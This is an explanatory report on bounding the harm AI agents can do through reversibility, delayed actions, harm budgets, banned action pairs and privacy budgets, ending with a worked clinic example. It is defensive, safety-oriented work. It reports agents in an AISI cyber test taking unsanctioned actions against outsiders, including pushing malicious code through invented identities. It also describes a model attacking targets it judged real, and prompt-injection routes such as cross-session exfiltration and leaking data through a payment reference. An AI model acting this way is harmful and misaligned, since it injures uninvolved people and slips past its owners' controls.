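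If only one of the 50 purchases is bad, the sample has a 6% chance of including it, but the loss is about £10. Sampling works for finding many small mistakes but would be a poor way to find one disastrous action, which the company has to single out by size or type.

### Four classes of action

Finding a mistake is of limited use if nobody can reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes.

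| Class | Example | What someone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a file | Nothing needs undoing |
| Exactly reversible | Creating a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay a fee |
| Permanent | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nothing that restores it |

They argue that once an agent has taken a wrong action that is compensable or permanent, better planning cannot remove the loss. Suppose an agent books a £200 ticket for the wrong day and the airline charges £40 to cancel. A cleverer agent might not have booked it, but no agent can now correct the mistake without losing the £40. If the action is permanent, no agent can reach the right result. These losses fall only if someone changes the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or by delaying the final step.

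Zhai and colleagues tested how agents cope when users change their instructions partway through a task. A method that undid only the work from the first conflicting step onwards scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 steps. Starting from scratch scored 3.17 but discarded 11.41 steps. An agent that knew about the change from the beginning scored 3.79. The tools were simulated, but the gap between 3.07 and 3.79 illustrates how much quality can still be lost after a good repair.

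Deciding which class an action belongs to is difficult in practice. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated how reversible 536 tools are. Their rating differed from the tool's own label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their ratings are drafts, so some of these differences may be their own mistakes. In experiments with files and databases, they found that recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. For example, a wrong price in a spreadsheet is easy to correct on Friday evening, but by Monday colleagues may have sent out fifty quotes based on it.

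### Software that reverses or delays actions

Zhai and colleagues trace their classes back to sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Software booking a holiday might reserve a hotel and a car, fail to get a flight, then cancel the car and then the hotel. If it has already emailed the travellers to confirm the trip, it can send a correction, but they may already have read the first message.

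In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) address this by delaying the email. Their software makes reversible bookings immediately and holds permanent actions until the rest of the job has succeeded. They tested it with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or timed out.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
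| Saga | 400 |
| Going back to a saved checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the permanent action in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero but needed more programming for each tool. The last row matters most for an owner because Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest that wrong labels could be common.

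Atomix stood out less at recovering from errors. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents using it finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for agents that went back to a checkpoint and at most 7% of tasks with the other methods. Atomix also can't guarantee that two permanent actions will either both happen or both not happen, because the second may fail after the first has gone through.

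Atomix doesn't verify that an email's contents are right, so if a job succeeded but booked a holiday in the wrong city, it would still release the confirmation. The owner can add a check before release. If that check were a person's approval, the email would wait for review without holding up the bookings.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. It records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands, and then measures how serious the fault is, based on alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. If the result is worse than before, it undoes the commands in reverse order. It refuses actions it cannot undo or makes them recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

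STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 test faults. A version that could try again but not undo its failed attempts fixed three, and a version with only one attempt fixed two. A failed repair often made the next one harder, so undoing failed repairs helped the agents succeed and also limited the damage.

Chen and colleagues prove that a completed repair attempt never leaves the fault more serious than it was before. The proof assumes that undoing works perfectly, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve when other systems are involved. It also doesn't cover what happens during the attempt. In one of their examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before STRATUS restores it to 15. Customers could lose service in the meantime, and restoring the system wouldn't reverse that loss. STRATUS also wouldn't undo a harm that its severity measure doesn't include.

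Refusing every action that lacks a good way to undo it can also stop useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. Average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work. For one of the stronger models, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure only completed tasks, so the check may have prevented harm that they don't reflect.

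### Which actions can wait

An action can safely wait for review if someone will probably notice a mistake while it can still be reversed, and if the owner can bear any loss that reversal won't recover. Suppose an agent buys a £200 ticket just after a review, and the airline will refund it in full if it is cancelled within 24 hours. Reviews take place every 12 hours and catch 60% of planted errors. The first review therefore has a 40% chance of missing a mistake, and the second takes place just as the refund period ends. The £200 could still be lost, so a cautious owner would count all of it towards the limit until a reviewer has approved the purchase.

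A permanent action needs approval in advance if its harm would be too large to accept or impossible to price, as when an agent sends private data to a stranger. An irreversible £5 payment loses only £5, so the agent can make it without approval if the full amount counts towards a cumulative limit. Faster alarms can't replace advance approval, because a single action can do all its harm before an alarm sounds. The simulated circuit breaker similarly reacted only after most of the purchases had been made.

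| Action | When to review it |
|---|---|
| Reading a file or drafting a document | Afterwards, if at all |
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Afterwards, but before other people rely on it |
| Making a refundable booking | Afterwards, well before the refund expires |
| Making a small final payment | Afterwards, with the full price counted towards the limit |
| Emailing a customer about something important | Before the software releases the message |
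| Deleting the only copy of a file | Before deletion, or afterwards if the software moves it to a backup |
| Making a final payment larger than the owner can afford to lose | Before the payment |

Delaying an action, or backing up what it changes, is usually better than refusing it, and leaves fewer decisions that a person has to make immediately. In the example with 180 careful reviews a day, the company could use the 30 left over from sampling to approve permanent actions before they happen. If the fleet needs more than 30 approvals, the rest should wait until the next day, because hurrying the reviewer would make the reviews less careful.

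## Actions whose harm cannot be added up in money

The simulated purchasing fleet could share one budget because every order had a price and a likely recovery rate. An email that exposes private data or a command that deletes the only copy of a file has neither. Owners can still restrict such actions with other kinds of limits. Experiments with agents support only one of these, a ban on certain combinations of actions. The case for the others rests on argument and examples.

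### Where the comparison with payments fails

Suppose a clinic's agent pays a £300 invoice twice and, the same evening, deletes a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The second payment uses £300 of the agent's budget, but there is no obvious figure for how much the deletion should use. It does no harm if someone restores the note in time, but otherwise the patient could die. The clinic could choose a figure, as courts and insurers do for injuries, but money and safety have no common unit that would settle which figure to use. The choice determines how many deletions the agent can make. With a £1,000 budget, charging £10 per deletion would allow 100 of them, while charging £1,000 would allow one.

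Nobody can take back a leaked secret the way a bank can return a mistaken payment. If an agent emails an employee's diagnosis to the whole company, its owner can delete the message from every inbox, but the colleagues who have read it will still know. Some leaks are easier to repair. A leaked password, for example, stops being useful once someone changes it.

Adding up charges also assumes that an action does the same harm whatever else the agent does. Reading the company's salary file does no harm by itself, and neither does emailing a recruiter, but an agent that does both can leak everyone's pay. If each charge equals the harm the action does alone, both charges are zero, and even a budget of zero would allow the leak. Charging heavily for every file the agent reads would stop its ordinary work. The sum can also be too high. Sending the same file to the same recruiter again adds little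 harm, but it would use as much of the budget as the first time.

A cap on the number of actions protects an owner who can survive a few mistakes. But suppose one command can delete a company's only customer database, which the company could not survive losing. Even a limit of one deletion between reviews would allow that loss, so no limit above zero is safe.

The people who bear the loss may also never have accepted the risk. With card payments, the bank chooses the limits and the shop agrees to the network's rules. But an agent that answers complaints online for a restaurant might wrongly accuse a named former waiter of theft. The owner might allow 20 unchecked posts a day because the restaurant could survive 20 bad ones, but that gives the waiter no reason to accept even one. A court could make the restaurant pay damages afterwards, which would encourage the owner to be careful, but the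 waiter would still have no say in the limit.

### An incident that no spending cap would have caught

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against people outside the test. The agents were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 actions beyond the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

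None of the conduct AISI describes involved a payment, so even a spending cap of zero would not have stopped it. Many of the steps, such as opening an account or posting a comment, are ordinary on their own. The people affected had not agreed to take part.

The conduct began on 25 July, and AISI's general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, so the earliest actions went undetected for up to three days. AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing the traffic. In several cases, it credits vigilant outsiders rather than a technical barrier with preventing something worse.

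Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. A company shouldn't expect the same rate from its own agents. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. Faulty instructions in some runs also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. The runs weren't independent either, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

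Something other than the agent has to decide which actions could hurt outsiders, because the agent's own judgement may be unreliable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

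### Separate budgets for separate harms

One alternative to a single price is to give each kind of harm its own budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, a charge can be a list of amounts when money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure share no unit. Their simulation used only money, so this part of the design is untested.

Suppose a company lets its agents lose £5,000, disclose ten customer records and cause two hours of downtime between reviews. Each action then counts against all three limits, and the enforcement point refuses any action that would exceed one of them. An agent that has disclosed ten records can't disclose an eleventh, even if it has lost none of the £5,000.

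The person who sets the limits needs an exchange rate between money and records, even though the enforcement point does not use one. Suppose raising the limit from ten records to 20 would bring in another £1,000 of profit a day. The owner decides whether to make the change, and the customers have no part in the decision. Agreeing to it means accepting up to ten more disclosures a day for £1,000, or £100 each, even if the owner never states that rate.

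Agents also trade one harm for another within their limits. Separate budgets cap each harm but don't specify which one the agent should avoid. If an agent can finish a job either by paying £400 for anonymised data or by disclosing one real record, and both budgets have room, the budgets give it no reason to avoid the disclosure. They also miss any harm that nobody thought to list. Budgets for money, records and downtime would not have covered the fake identities in AISI's incident. An action that fits no category should therefore wait for approval.

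### Scores that put every harm on one scale

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for irreversible actions by military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0, for a database query that changes nothing, to 1, for sending an authorisation to release a weapon. The system adds up the scores, and the agent has to pause for a person's approval when the total reaches a budget set by the commander.

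In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 but share a total of 25, so they can't all use their full allowance. The shared total guards against many small commitments that together become hard to reverse. A separate rule, which needs no adding up, limits a drone that misses a scheduled check with its operator to reversible actions until the check takes place.

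Irreversible harms don't add up in the way the budget assumes. Twenty actions with a score of 0.05 use as much of the budget as one authorisation to release a weapon. If the budget were the only control, a drone could send five such authorisations before it had to pause. The scale also stops at 1, so one irreversible action can't count for more than that, whether it endangers one person or a hundred. People can agree fairly easily that one action is worse than another, but adding the scores requires saying how much worse, which is much harder. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real data, but better data wouldn't by itself make the harms additive.

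*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) calculates a score from three ratings: how many people or systems an action affects, how hard it is to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. The default weights are 0.4 for each of the first two ratings and 0.2 for sensitivity. The table shows the scores for Muruaga's own illustrative ratings with these weights, and again with weights of 0.6 for sensitivity and 0.2 for each of the others.

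| What the agent uses or changes | Reach | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Default score | Score if sensitivity matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Live company database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

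With the default weights, an outside email counts for more than a customer's record. With the other weights, the customer's record counts for more than the email and even the company's live database. The weights set how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others, so a company that installs the software without changing them accepts someone else's judgment. The sum also has the same problem as Sahoo's, since by default seven people's calendar entries score 0.98 in total, more than the database.

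### Banning combinations of actions

Muruaga's system doesn't rely on scores alone. It controls a session, which is one run of a task including any sub-agents, and checks each tool call outside the model. It sets six ceilings at the start:

- how many times agents may pass work on to further agents
- the total score for what they could affect
- the number of irreversible actions
- the most sensitive class of data they may use
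- how far they may combine actions from different areas, such as banking and email
- the cost of computing

The agent can't raise these ceilings, and a sub-agent's are never higher than its parent's. By default, the ceiling on the total score falls by 30% each time an agent delegates, so a ceiling of 1.0 becomes 0.7 for a sub-agent and 0.49 for the next one down. Anything the parent has already used also counts against the sub-agent. Muruaga proves that what an agent can affect never grows along a chain of delegation. But the proof covers only one chain at a time, so several sub-agents of the same parent would still need a shared counter.

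An agent that read the salary file and emailed a recruiter might stay under all six ceilings. To prevent such combinations, the owner lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in a session. If "read confidential data" and "send outside the company" are a listed pair, an agent that has done one can't do the other. A fixed charge for each action could not achieve this, because the charge for an outside email would have to be zero until the agent read the file and unlimited afterwards.

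Companies have long had similar rules for staff. The conceptual paper *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a person who may draft one payment instruction and approve another, but may not do both in the same workflow.

The system can also ban longer sequences of actions. An agent might read a confidential file, copy part of it into a new document and send that document to a colleague who shouldn't see it. A ban on outside email wouldn't stop this, so the system can instead ban those three steps in that order.

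If every outcome the owner wants to prevent needs both actions from at least one listed pair, no series of permitted actions can produce it, because the system refuses the second action once the first is in the session's history. This proof assumes that the list is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the system checks one action at a time. If it checked two at once, two sub-agents could each attempt one action from a pair and both pass. A user can lift a banned pair before the session starts by explicitly authorising both actions, for example by asking the agent to read a contract and send it to a client.

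Muruaga tested the system on three public collections of attacks. For InjecAgent and ASB, the test checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates a model that an attacker fully controls, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own resistance to attack. The system also compared each action with a description of the user's task, and this comparison provided most of the protection against deletion and unwanted changes.

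| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo: sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deletion and removal | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

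This method doesn't work on the attacks behind the 60.4%. They needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take, so there was no combination to ban. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks got through. In 14 of these, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as adding a calendar event. In the other four, Muruaga's list lacked a pair that would have blocked the deletion.

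One missing pair or wrong label can let attacks through. When Muruaga removed one pair, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The stealthy attacks that succeeded on ASB used data-export tools that the system had labelled as writing a file instead of sending data out. With the right label, an existing pair would have blocked them. The lists are short, with three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences in each setting. Most of the difficulty lies in imagining every bad outcome and labelling every tool correctly.

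Muruaga also tested the system against attacks designed with knowledge of how it worked, and the system blocked 23 of 24 variants. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in the next, which worked because the system's history starts again with each session. An agent that works every day and keeps notes could do this by accident. One of the blocked variants hid its steps among harmless actions. The AgentDojo tests didn't cover attackers who do this over many turns, because the attack always came straight after the first legitimate action. All the tests were synthetic.

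The protection made the agents less useful. Muruaga had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt users' tasks in 949 combinations of task and attack. The share of tasks it completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict rules, which refused any action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Under the strict rules, completion fell most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%, and only from 59.8% to 55.7% in travel. In a separate comparison, Progent, a rival system with hand-written rules, blocked all attacks and had a completion rate about 1.6 points higher than that of Muruaga's system, which Muruaga counted as equivalent.

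### Actions with an allowance of zero

If an action could be disastrous even once, its allowance should be zero, so the agent always has to wait for approval. The agent can often still prepare the action. Armesto and Kolb suggest rules such as letting an agent draft a message but not send it, disconnect a suspect computer but not delete its data, or hold a fare but not buy the ticket. The agent's owner then decides only whether to take the last step.

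The approval has to apply to one exact action, or the agent could reuse it. In Muruaga's system, an approval works once, expires, and covers only an action with the specified details. Permission to delete one folder doesn't allow the agent to delete another, or to delete a new folder with the same name next week.

A zero allowance also depends on the reviewer refusing forbidden requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the most helpful display approved 24.2% of them. If each request independently had that chance of approval, an agent that asked three times would get at least one approval 56% of the time. An owner should therefore limit how often the agent may repeat a refused request.

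### A privacy budget that does add up

A budget can work without prices if someone can prove how the harm accumulates. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, makes such a proof possible for statistics about people. For example, if an agent answers questions about how many of a company's staff have diabetes, software adds a random amount to the true number before each answer goes out. This makes it hard to tell whether the count includes any particular person.

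The privacy loss, ε, limits how far one person's data can change the chance of any answer. Take two databases that differ only in one person's record. For every set of possible answers S,

P(answer in S from the first) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S from the second).

With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. For a count, the software can achieve this by adding a random error that averages 10 in size. If 212 employees have diabetes, the answer might be 205 or 224.

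When the software answers two questions with fresh random errors, the factors multiply. Since e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2, the losses add. Ten questions at 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of at most 1.0, a factor of about 2.72. Suppose someone knows every other employee's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna has diabetes. Ten answers can raise that estimate to at most 73%. If the budget is 1.0, the software refuses the eleventh question.

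This addition rule is a theorem that holds whatever order the questions come in, even if each question depends on the previous answer. If fifty agents draw on the same budget and pool what they learn, answers that seem harmless alone still can't combine to leak more than the budget allows.

A review can reset a cumulative spending limit but not the privacy budget. Whoever received the ten answers still has them, so another ten questions would bring the total to 2.0 even if the reviewer found nothing wrong.

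Differential privacy's guarantee covers only answers with random errors added. If an agent emails Anna's actual record, the privacy loss has no finite limit. Differential privacy also doesn't protect a company's own secrets, such as a planned merger, or prevent people from guessing Anna's health from general facts about her age group. The privacy loss, ε, measures how much someone could learn about Anna, but doesn't measure how much that would hurt her. A loss of 1.0 counts the same whether it concerns her favourite film or an HIV diagnosis, so somebody still has to judge what total is acceptable.

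### Limits of time, area and number

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Rules for these weapons restrict when and where they may operate instead of adding up the harm they do. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires measures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get further input from its operator.

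Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the previous version of the directive limited only time, and that the new wording allows constraints other than time and area. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, which amounts to an allowance of zero. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. A cap on the number of engagements is one way to limit scale.

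Each limit deals with a different danger. A commander who activates a weapon knows who is nearby at that moment, but a bus full of civilians could arrive an hour later. A time limit restricts how outdated the commander's knowledge can get, and an area limit restricts who could be in range. A cap on engagements restricts how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, though a single engagement can still kill many people. The limits come from official requirements and recommendations, which don't show how well they work in combat.

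An agent's owner can use the same approach. Permission to email 40 named customers about a late delivery could expire after an hour, since the delivery might arrive by then. The equivalent of area is the set of accounts, folders and recipients the agent can reach.

### Setting limits for one agent

Suppose the clinic's agent can pay suppliers, send email and delete files, and a manager reviews its work at nine each morning. The clinic can afford to lose £600, so the agent has a cumulative limit of £600 and a limit of £200 per payment. The agent can pay only suppliers on a list it can't edit. Each payment counts in full toward the cumulative limit because the clinic has no records for estimating how much it would recover.

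The manager limits appointment reminders to the number the staff could correct even if all of them were wrong. A receptionist needs about three minutes to phone a patient who received the wrong time, and the clinic can spare two hours for these calls, so the agent may send 40 reminders between reviews. Software fills in a fixed template from the booking system, and the agent can't add anything to it.

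The agent may also send up to ten emails to suppliers without approval, unless it has used patient records. Once it has used them, every email it writes needs approval. Emails to patients always need approval. To close the gap Muruaga found, the rule must also apply when the agent uses notes or files it made from the records, even in later sessions.

The agent may delete up to 200 files by moving them into a bin that it can't empty. The bin keeps files for 13 months, because the clinic might not notice for a year that an annual tax document is missing. The agent can't delete or edit patient records, which protects the allergy note.

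| Tool | What the agent may do between reviews | What needs approval | The worst outcome within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Spend £600, at most £200 at a time, with listed suppliers | Larger payments and new suppliers | The clinic loses £600 |
| Email | Send 40 reminders, and ten emails to suppliers if it hasn't used patient records | Other emails | Forty patients get the wrong time, some miss treatment, and ten suppliers get misleading messages |
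| Deletion | Move 200 files to the bin, but no patient records | Permanent deletion | Staff can't find 200 files until someone restores them |

The manager can't add up the harms in the last column. But one planted instruction could cause all of them on the same night, so the manager has to decide whether the clinic, and the patients who might miss treatment, could bear them all at once.

The three tools also need to share one history. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to reveal a patient's diagnosis. The email rule blocks the agent from emailing it, but the agent could pay the supplier £1 and write the diagnosis in the payment reference, using almost none of the £600. To prevent this, the manager can have software fill in the reference with the invoice number, or treat every payment as a message to someone outside the clinic.
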